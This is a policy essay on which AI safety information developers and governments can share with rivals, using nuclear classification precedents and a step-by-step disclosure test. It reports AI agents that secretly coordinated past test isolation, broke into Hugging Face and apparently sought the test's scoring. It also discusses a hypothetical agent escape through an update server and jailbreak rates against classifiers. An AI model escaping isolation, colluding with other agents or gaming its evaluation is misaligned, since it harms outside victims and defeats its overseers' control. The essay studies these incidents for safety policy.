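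This approach fits the historical cases better than a ban on technical subjects or a policy of publishing everything. The United States described a simple lock in public, told France about types of component, and worked with Russian engineers on a monitoring system while both sides kept its limits secret. An AI developer could likewise publish a description of a new kind of failure, let a rival run a test inside a secure enclave, and keep its training method secret.

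Deciding which techniques can be separated from capabilities is hard. Blomquist and colleagues list evaluation frameworks as separable when they assess safety properties but as tied to capability when they need sophisticated AI reasoning, and one test could easily do both. They also name interpretability tools among the work that developers could credibly separate, yet warn that better interpretability may enable riskier uses of AI. A developer that follows such a list would still have to examine each technique, and the people who understand it best usually work for the developer, which may have commercial reasons to call it sensitive. An intermediary could check that claim only by seeing the secret, so the developer would have to trust one more party with it.

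Agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because many of the experts work together and their papers aren't independent opinions. Three of the Blomquist paper's authors also worked on the Bucknall paper, as did a researcher from IAPS. Saad Siddiqui, one of the Bucknall paper's two lead authors, advised on the IAPS brief and helped write the paper from which Kimmel took some of his topics. There is nothing improper about this in a small field.

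### Observations that could test the judgments

Researchers could start by asking separate panels, ideally in both countries, to rate the same list of techniques on the same scale before seeing each other's answers. If the panels disagreed widely, a single group's table of ratings would deserve little weight, though close agreement wouldn't prove the ratings right. The list would have to name specific techniques, such as a test for deception or a filter for questions about pathogens, because a word like "evaluations" covers many different techniques.

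An experiment could measure proliferation more directly. One team of engineers would receive a full explanation of a safety method, a second the same explanation without the sensitive details, and a third nothing. All three would have the same model, computing power and time. If the second team's model became as safe as the first team's without becoming more capable than the third team's, removing the details would have worked for that method. If it became no safer than the third team's, the shortened explanation would have been useless. The experiment would need several teams of each kind, because one unusually good engineer could otherwise decide the result.

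Unintended disclosure needs a different test. A developer could ask outside analysts to estimate its unreleased model's score on a hacking test, give them notes from a rehearsed track II meeting, and then ask them again. If their estimates moved much closer to the true score, the meeting revealed something about the model, even if no speaker broke a rule. Repeating this with different agendas would show whether nontechnical meetings reveal less, as RAND expects. The developer would have to trust the analysts with whatever they worked out, so it might prefer an older model whose abilities it no longer needs to hide.

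The poll's ratings of feasibility will be easier to check. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue on AI. If it makes progress on several of the topics that the former officials rated below 50 per cent, they were too pessimistic. Failure on all of them would only weakly support their view, because a quarrel over Taiwan or export controls could end the talks before anyone discussed AI safety.

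## Observed practice: what AI developers and governments share about safety, and what they withhold

AI developers already share some safety information with competitors, and governments have begun to share some with allies and rivals. These decisions about what to share are a different kind of evidence from the experts' ratings, because a company or government that misjudges a disclosure suffers the consequences itself.

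### Two competitors test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, the competing AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already available to customers. Each company gave the other access through the interface it offers to paying developers, and relaxed some of the outer filters that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company had to hand over its model weights or explain how it had trained its models.

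Some of the results were unflattering. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and got more wrong. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. The results also showed what each company thought worth testing. Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and attempts to undermine human oversight, and OpenAI tested, among other things, how well models resisted jailbreaks.

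Because the models were already on sale, the exercise revealed little about how strong either company's next model would be. Each company could also have run many of the tests without the other's help, though the filters would have blocked some. Testing an unreleased model would have been much harder to agree on.

At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Testing and ordinary use go through the same interface, and anyone who tests a competitor's model for safety also sees how capable it is, which Anthropic's rules on use could not prevent.

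### Private warnings between companies

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts at misuse, and worrying new capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A company that tells competitors about a weakness in its model gives them something they could use against the company. But the competitors' models often have the same weakness, so they have just as much reason to fix it and keep it from attackers. A rival government may have no such reason, particularly if it wants to exploit the weakness itself.

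A developer gives up more by warning others about a worrying capability, because the warning reveals to competitors how strong its model is, perhaps before the model goes on sale. In the agreement, six competitors accepted this category in principle. Members exchange these warnings privately, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone has sent one or how much detail it contained.

### What a system card leaves out

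Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, reports a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The card omits the plans but gives their scores, which were about 2.5 times as high for people who could use Claude Opus 4 as for those who had only the internet.

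A rival can learn about the model's capability for this kind of work from that figure. Anthropic had a reason to publish it, because the company was introducing stricter safeguards with the model and had to explain why they might be necessary. A rival or a terrorist would learn much more from the plans themselves.

The card contains far less about nuclear weapons. It states that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the agency gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance, so Anthropic does not learn everything the testers found about its model.

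### A safeguard explained in public

In early 2025 Anthropic published a method for building misuse classifiers, the programs that block harmful requests and answers. It calls them constitutional classifiers. The developer first lists what the model may and may not discuss. A language model then turns the list into many example conversations, and the developer trains the classifiers on these. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

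Anthropic also published how well the method worked. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by about 24 per cent.

A competitor could build its own classifiers from this description and decide whether they were worth the extra cost. An attacker would learn that about 440 of the 10,000 attempts still got through, but not which ones. Anthropic kept the trained classifiers private, so outsiders could not search them for weak points on their own computers.

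### Reports on an attack by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

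A rival that reads this disclosure learns that OpenAI's agents can organize themselves in large numbers and break into a real company, which is more revealing than a score on a hacking test. The disclosure is also more useful to other developers, who may rely on the same kind of isolation and can now check whether their own agents have found a way around it.

OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. If agents misbehave only on their developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to disclose it, so published reports may give a poor idea of how often this happens.

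### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to study the safety of AI models. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed an international network that did not include China.

For their first joint test, members of the network chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already made public. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in different languages. They wanted to learn why testers get different results from what is supposedly the same test. Small choices, such as how to word a question or mark an answer, can change a score.

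A second exercise compared the safety of models' answers in ten languages. A third, in 2025, dealt with AI agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Although its members are mostly friendly governments, the network began with a public model and fairly harmless subjects, which required no company's secrets. It moved to a more sensitive subject after its members had worked together for some months. Ding's theory would predict this order, but the growing importance of AI agents could also explain it.

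### The American and Chinese announcements

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety, but they have published much less about what they will share. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to the Chinese state television report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (央视新闻). China's commerce ministry listed the trade subjects on which the two sides had agreed, such as tariff reductions. On AI it said only that they had held the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

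After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, their governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese government calls it AI. Both governments promised another exchange no later than November.

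Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a hack that used AI, or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

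The definition affects how much an alert would give away. A market crash is public within minutes, so reporting one reveals little. A government that reports a stolen model admits that its security failed and tells its rival that someone else has the weights. The rival might then try to obtain them too.

The Straits Times also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese electricity network. Washington could tell Beijing when the intrusion began and which network addresses to block without revealing much about the model. To show that nobody had ordered the attack, it might have to hand over the agent's instructions and a record of what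 it did, which would reveal how the company tests its models and how well those models can hack. A government that fears an attack needs both a warning and a convincing reassurance, but the reassurance reveals much more.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This was the most technical subject either government had mentioned in public. Such an exchange might reveal little, if officials compared who has to approve a model before release, or a good deal, if engineers compared techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

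Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account in Global Times, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

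Bessent was more specific the next day. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

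This kind of rule is easy to share because it doesn't explain how to follow it, so neither side has to describe its weapons or command system. For the same reason, neither side can see whether the other is following the rule. For example, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is at least formally involved in the decision, but an outsider would have to see inside the command system to find out how long he took.

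The next AI dialogue between China and the United States was due on 27 November. Officials had been working out the agenda, participants and topics, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. On 24 November, the Chinese news site 财新网 (Caixin) published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in which Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The announcements from September and the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting contain no agreed test, safety method or definition of an incident, though officials may have settled more in private.

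### Why the two governments are talking

American officials have reasons for holding these talks besides making Chinese AI safer. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expect the talks to show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. The United States had a similar motive in its nuclear safety talks with France. This expectation is public, so Chinese delegates have good reason to describe their problems only in general terms.

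Confidence in its lead may make it easier for the United States to take part in discussions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve them. The best-equipped laboratory in Collins's laser study was also the most willing to help others. But a government can feel confident enough to talk and still share very little. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories had to stay ahead.

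### Caution and commercial secrecy look the same

In all these cases, the parties were more willing to describe a danger or report how a model behaved than to explain how they had built the model. This is consistent with a fear of helping rivals, but also with companies only protecting their products. A developer could say it left out the details of a biological test because they were dangerous, when the real reason was that the test was badly designed. Somebody without a commercial interest would have to compare the full results with the published ones to find out which reason was true.

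It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a disclosure helped a rival, because companies rarely publish enough about their development work. If a competitor's next model resists jailbreaks better, its engineers may have used Anthropic's description of its classifiers, or they may already have been working on something similar.

Computer security offers a clearer example of a protective disclosure that led to harm. In December 2021 the public learned of a serious flaw, later called Log4Shell, in free software that a vast number of companies used. The developers had prepared a fix, and users had to know about the flaw to install it. Attackers learned of the flaw at the same time and began searching the internet for unpatched computers. The security company Cloudflare found signs that somebody had used the flaw about nine days before it became public, but saw mass attacks only after the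 disclosure.

Without the disclosure, those first attackers could have continued, so the harm does not show that disclosing the flaw was a mistake. Investigators could see the disclosure's effect because network companies record attacks as they happen, and these attacks used one recognizable flaw. If someone took a general idea from a system card or an incident report and developed it in private for a year, investigators would find much less evidence.

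## A step-by-step test for a proposed disclosure

Investigators can seldom trace harm back to a general explanation, so a sharer has to judge the risk before explaining anything. Governments already do this with military secrets, using written rules that cover individual facts rather than whole subjects.

### How a classification guide divides a subject

In his notes, Ding cites 1986 guidance from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. The guidance listed which facts about coded nuclear locks (PALs) were unclassified. With such a list, engineers can check each fact they want to mention and leave out the secret ones, without having to decide whether the whole subject of locks is secret.

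Officials call a full list of this kind a security classification guide. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5200.1-H* (1999), a handbook for people who write these guides, includes a sample guide for an unnamed military system. The system's maximum altitude is confidential and its top speed is secret, but the statements that it flies "in excess of 50,000 feet" and is "supersonic" are unclassified.

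An official who wants to classify a fact has to judge how much its disclosure would damage national security. Under the handbook's rules, a fact is Confidential if disclosure would be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official should also find out what people have published on the subject, what other countries have achieved without publishing it, and how much those countries know about unpublished American work. The official should then ask how much sooner others could have reached the same point with the details, and whether news of the achievement would spur another country to try.

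The government can't classify information it has officially released, but an unauthorized leak doesn't count as a release. This distinction matters in talks between rivals because a delegate who repeats a leaked figure confirms it.

Many facts become less sensitive with time, so the writer of a guide sets a date or event after which each fact is no longer secret. In the sample guide, a delivery route stays confidential until the last delivery arrives. In the Department of Energy's *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005), a short entry may begin "The fact that" and end with a ruling and how long it lasts. One sample entry protects a fact for 40 years. Another protects information until the technology is out of use and the government has officially disclosed it.

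### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Judging facts one at a time can miss what a rival could learn by combining them. In an invented example, one paper says a missile's sensing device waits until the missile has gained 600 metres per second in speed, and another says this takes ten seconds. Neither paper gives the missile's acceleration, but a reader of both can divide the speed gained by the time to get an average of 60 m/s², about six times the acceleration of gravity.

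The Department of Defense handbook lets a guide set rules for combinations of facts. A document might be unclassified if it leaves out fact X, Confidential if it includes X, and Secret if it includes both X and Y. Sometimes only the connection between two things is secret. In the sample guide, the characteristics of an ordinary commercial radio receiver are unclassified, but the fact that this particular system uses it is secret. The current manual, the department's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), requires officials to include their decisions about combinations in the guide, which it calls "classification by compilation".

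Nobody can check every combination of facts. Twenty facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a rival may also add facts from its own spies. The danger can also grow suddenly. Suppose a rival is considering 1,000 possible designs for a device, and each of three unrelated facts fits one design in ten. The first fact leaves about 100 designs, the second about ten, and the third about one. A reviewer who looked only at the third fact would think it as harmless as the first. Reviewers therefore need a record of what the recipient has already learned, including from other people in the same government or company.

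### Policies on hazardous findings

Some AI safety organizations have published rules for sharing their own discoveries. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies AI alignment, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. One reason was that researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to keep asking whether each new idea was safe to share.

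Conjecture, a London company that also works on alignment, published a different kind of policy in 2022. It sorts information by who may see it: named individuals, a fixed group, or anyone. This helps people decide who should hear a finding, but not how much of it to explain.

Official guidance for researchers with foreign partners has a similar gap. Bucknall and colleagues describe checks of a partner's identity and military links, sanctions lists, and lists of goods that need an export licence, but note that few of these checks deal with the details of a particular technology. Two disclosures to the same partner could therefore pass the same checks even if one explained a general principle and the other supplied working code.

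### The test

The following test combines these rules with the evidence from nuclear weapons, cars and AI. No government or company is known to use it.

1. Name the accident that the disclosure should prevent, and write down the least that the recipient must know to prevent it.
2. Start with the lowest level of detail in the table below and move up one level at a time.
3. At each level, ask whether the explanation could make the recipient's systems more powerful, reveal what the sharer's systems can do, weaken the sharer's defences, or give a hostile partner useful access. Check what is already public and what the recipient could work out from earlier disclosures.
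4. Stop at the lowest level that would prevent the accident. If that level costs too much, look for a lower one that would prevent some accidents, or say nothing.
5. Before disclosing anything, ask someone who understands the capability side, and who did not propose the disclosure, to review the plan.

| Level of detail | Example: coded nuclear lock | Example: filter for harmful requests to an AI model |
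|---|---|---|
| Existence | Our weapons have locks | We screen requests |
| Requirement | Nobody can arm the weapon without a code | The filter must block questions about making nerve gas but allow school chemistry |
| Principle | A switch interrupts the arming signal until someone enters the code | A program trained on examples checks each request |
| Architecture | Where the switch sits and what protects it | Which programs check a request, and in what order |
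| Parameters or code | The code and the exact electrical signals | The trained filter and the score at which it blocks a request |
| Hands-on help | Engineers fit a lock to the recipient's warhead | Engineers build and test a filter with the recipient |

The first step takes some discipline, because engineers asked about a safety measure will naturally explain all of it. If a rival only needs to know that soldiers can arm a weapon without orders and that a switch can stop them, sharing the history of the switch's design adds risk with no safety benefit.

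Higher levels generally give more help in building the measure, but they aren't always more dangerous. Revealing that a dangerous ability exists can do harm without further details, so a sharer has to ask the questions even at the first level. Hands-on help sometimes reveals less than a drawing, as with the Russian warhead monitoring system, so a sharer can offer it without first handing over everything at the levels below.

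The reviewer in the last step should know how people build the dangerous capability as well as how they prevent accidents. Someone who trains models is more likely than a safety researcher to notice when a testing technique would also improve a model. If the disclosure concerns a safeguard, the reviewer should also consult someone who knows how attackers get past such safeguards. As a precedent, the Department of Defense requires officials who write a guide containing nuclear weapon information to coordinate with its office for nuclear matters.

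### Four worked cases

| Case | Accident to prevent | Least the recipient must know | Main danger | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early PAL | A soldier fires a weapon without orders | A coded switch can interrupt the arming signal | Very small, since an attacker would first need a weapon | Principle |
| Late PAL | A thief bypasses the lock on a stolen weapon | How to build a lock into the recipient's own warhead | Reveals American warhead design and ways to defeat American locks | Principle, which gives only part of the benefit |
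| AI incident report | An agent escapes from a test | How the isolation failed and how to notice a similar failure | Reveals the model's abilities, or a weakness that is still open | Principle, plus the part of the architecture that failed |
| Test of biological capability | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Which kinds of help are dangerous, and how to organize a reliable test | Dangerous questions, answers and elicitation techniques | Requirement |

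The early lock passes easily. With the late lock, the sharer has to withhold the details that the recipient most needs, but it can still explain that a lock should limit the number of guesses and that an attempt to bypass it should disable the weapon. The recipient's engineers could design toward those requirements. If they then described their design, the sharer could tell them whether it was broadly right.

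Even in incident reporting, which RAND considers one of the safer subjects, a developer has to choose what to share. Suppose an AI agent escaped through a server that supplied software updates to its test environment. Other developers need to know that agents can escape through update servers and what an escape looks like in the network records. They don't need the agent's full instructions, the number of attempts it made, or its score on other hacking tests.

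The biological test is the hardest of the four because the questions and the right answers may both be dangerous. The Department of Defense handbook treats military test equipment as unclassified unless its settings reveal a secret about the thing it tests. A developer could divide the biological test in a similar way, sharing the software that runs it and marks the answers but keeping the questions, the correct answers and any sensitive threshold secret. If a rival wanted a result for its own model, the two sides could run the hidden questions in a secure enclave.

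A requirement might be too general for a developer that has never tested for biological risks. That developer may need expert help, which is safer coming from its own government than from a rival. If no such help is available, the test doesn't settle what to disclose, and the sharer has to decide whether the chance of an accident justifies a riskier explanation.

### Comparing benefits with costs

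IAPS deliberately leaves open how to weigh avoiding leaks against avoiding accidents. A simple calculation can show what a decision depends on, even though nobody can measure the quantities in it. The example here is the escape through the update server, assuming the sharer has already repaired the weakness.

All the numbers below are invented. A serious accident that reaches the sharer's country counts as a loss of 100 points. The rival has a 10 per cent chance of causing one in this way over the next year. Acting on a report would halve that chance, so a report the rival acts on is worth 5 points to the sharer. The sharer loses 5 points if the rival learns how capable the sharer's model is.

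| Disclosure | Chance that the rival acts | Expected benefit | Chance of revealing the model's ability | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Short report | 60% | 3.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Report with the agent's full logs | 70% | 3.5 | 60% | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The short report is better than the full logs by 1.5 points, but a sharer that compared the full logs only with saying nothing would hand them over, because their expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. Each level of detail therefore has to add more benefit than harm compared with the level below it.

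This answer assumes that the rival doesn't already know how capable the model is. It may know if the victim of an attack has described the attack in public. If it does, the expected harm from both reports falls to zero, and the full logs become the better choice by 3.5 points to 3. Whether to send any report depends mainly on the rival's willingness to act. With the original estimates of harm, the short report is worth sending only if the rival has a more than 20 per cent chance of acting on it.

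Timing can also reverse the answer. Suppose the weakness has not been repaired yet, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will use the short report to do 40 points of damage. Publishing then adds 4 points of expected damage, so the sharer should wait. If the repair takes a month, waiting loses about a twelfth of the 3-point benefit, or 0.25 points, which is much less than 4.

The sharer may not even lose by revealing its model's ability. A rival that has overestimated the model might take fewer risks to catch up if it knew the truth. IAPS cites two mathematical models of technology races, with different results. In one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous. In a later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of finishing first. IAPS cautions that both rely on strong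 assumptions, such as that each developer acts as a single rational decision-maker.

### Objections to the test

Reviewers can't foresee every use of the information they approve. Few would have expected interpretability research to help people design more efficient models. A whole field can also become sensitive after people have shared its results freely. Bucknall and colleagues cite AI in the early 2000s and nuclear research before governments treated it as a national security matter.

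The Department of Defense requires officials to review their classification guidance at least every five years. Officials can then release facts that no longer matter, but they can't retract an explanation that has turned out to be more dangerous than expected. A sharer can reduce this risk by disclosing a little at a time and watching what the recipient does with it. This works better for hands-on help, which the sharer can stop, than for a principle, which the recipient can keep using without further contact.

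Reviewers may also need to know secrets in order to recognize them. The Department of Defense handbook gives an imaginary example in which two European countries have secretly allowed American aircraft to fly over them. A guide that tells staff to keep one country's permission secret has to name the country, so the guide must be secret too. In a real case, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists requested the Department of Energy's guide in 2006, and the department removed parts of it before releasing it because it feared that terrorists could learn how it protected information.

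The department's guide also offers a partial solution, an appendix of key words and phrases that may indicate nuclear weapon information. A reviewer without the authority to rule on that information only has to notice a possible problem and can then pass the document to someone with that authority. An AI developer could give its delegates a similar list and ask a few specialists to decide the doubtful cases. But the list would be useful to a rival that obtained it, and a small developer may have no specialist who is independent of the project. If the danger concerns a government's biological or nuclear secrets, the developer may have nobody who can judge it.

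Caution can also become a habit. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter in the 1997 report of an American commission on government secrecy, describes employees who marked documents "Entire Text Classified" although they were supposed to show which parts were secret. Marking everything saves work and avoids missing something, but it makes it harder for later readers to see what needs protection. Reviewers of safety disclosures have a further incentive to refuse, because colleagues can blame them if they approve a disclosure and a leak follows, whereas few people will ever know if a warning they withheld might have prevented an accident abroad.

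Rules can counter this habit to some extent. Under the current manual, Department of Defense officials should be ready to describe in writing the specific damage they expect from a disclosure. A reviewer of a safety disclosure could do the same, and name the accident that a refusal might allow. The reviewer should then have to explain why sharing less detail would not be safe enough, instead of rejecting the whole subject.

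Refusals could also expire. American rules automatically declassify many historical records after 25 years unless an exemption applies, though the rules don't cover information about nuclear weapon design. AI changes too quickly to wait that long, so a refusal might expire after six months unless the reviewer renewed it. Even six months is too long to hold back a warning about a failure that other developers could suffer next week. The sharer could then immediately send the part that everyone agrees is safe and let the reviewer consider the rest.
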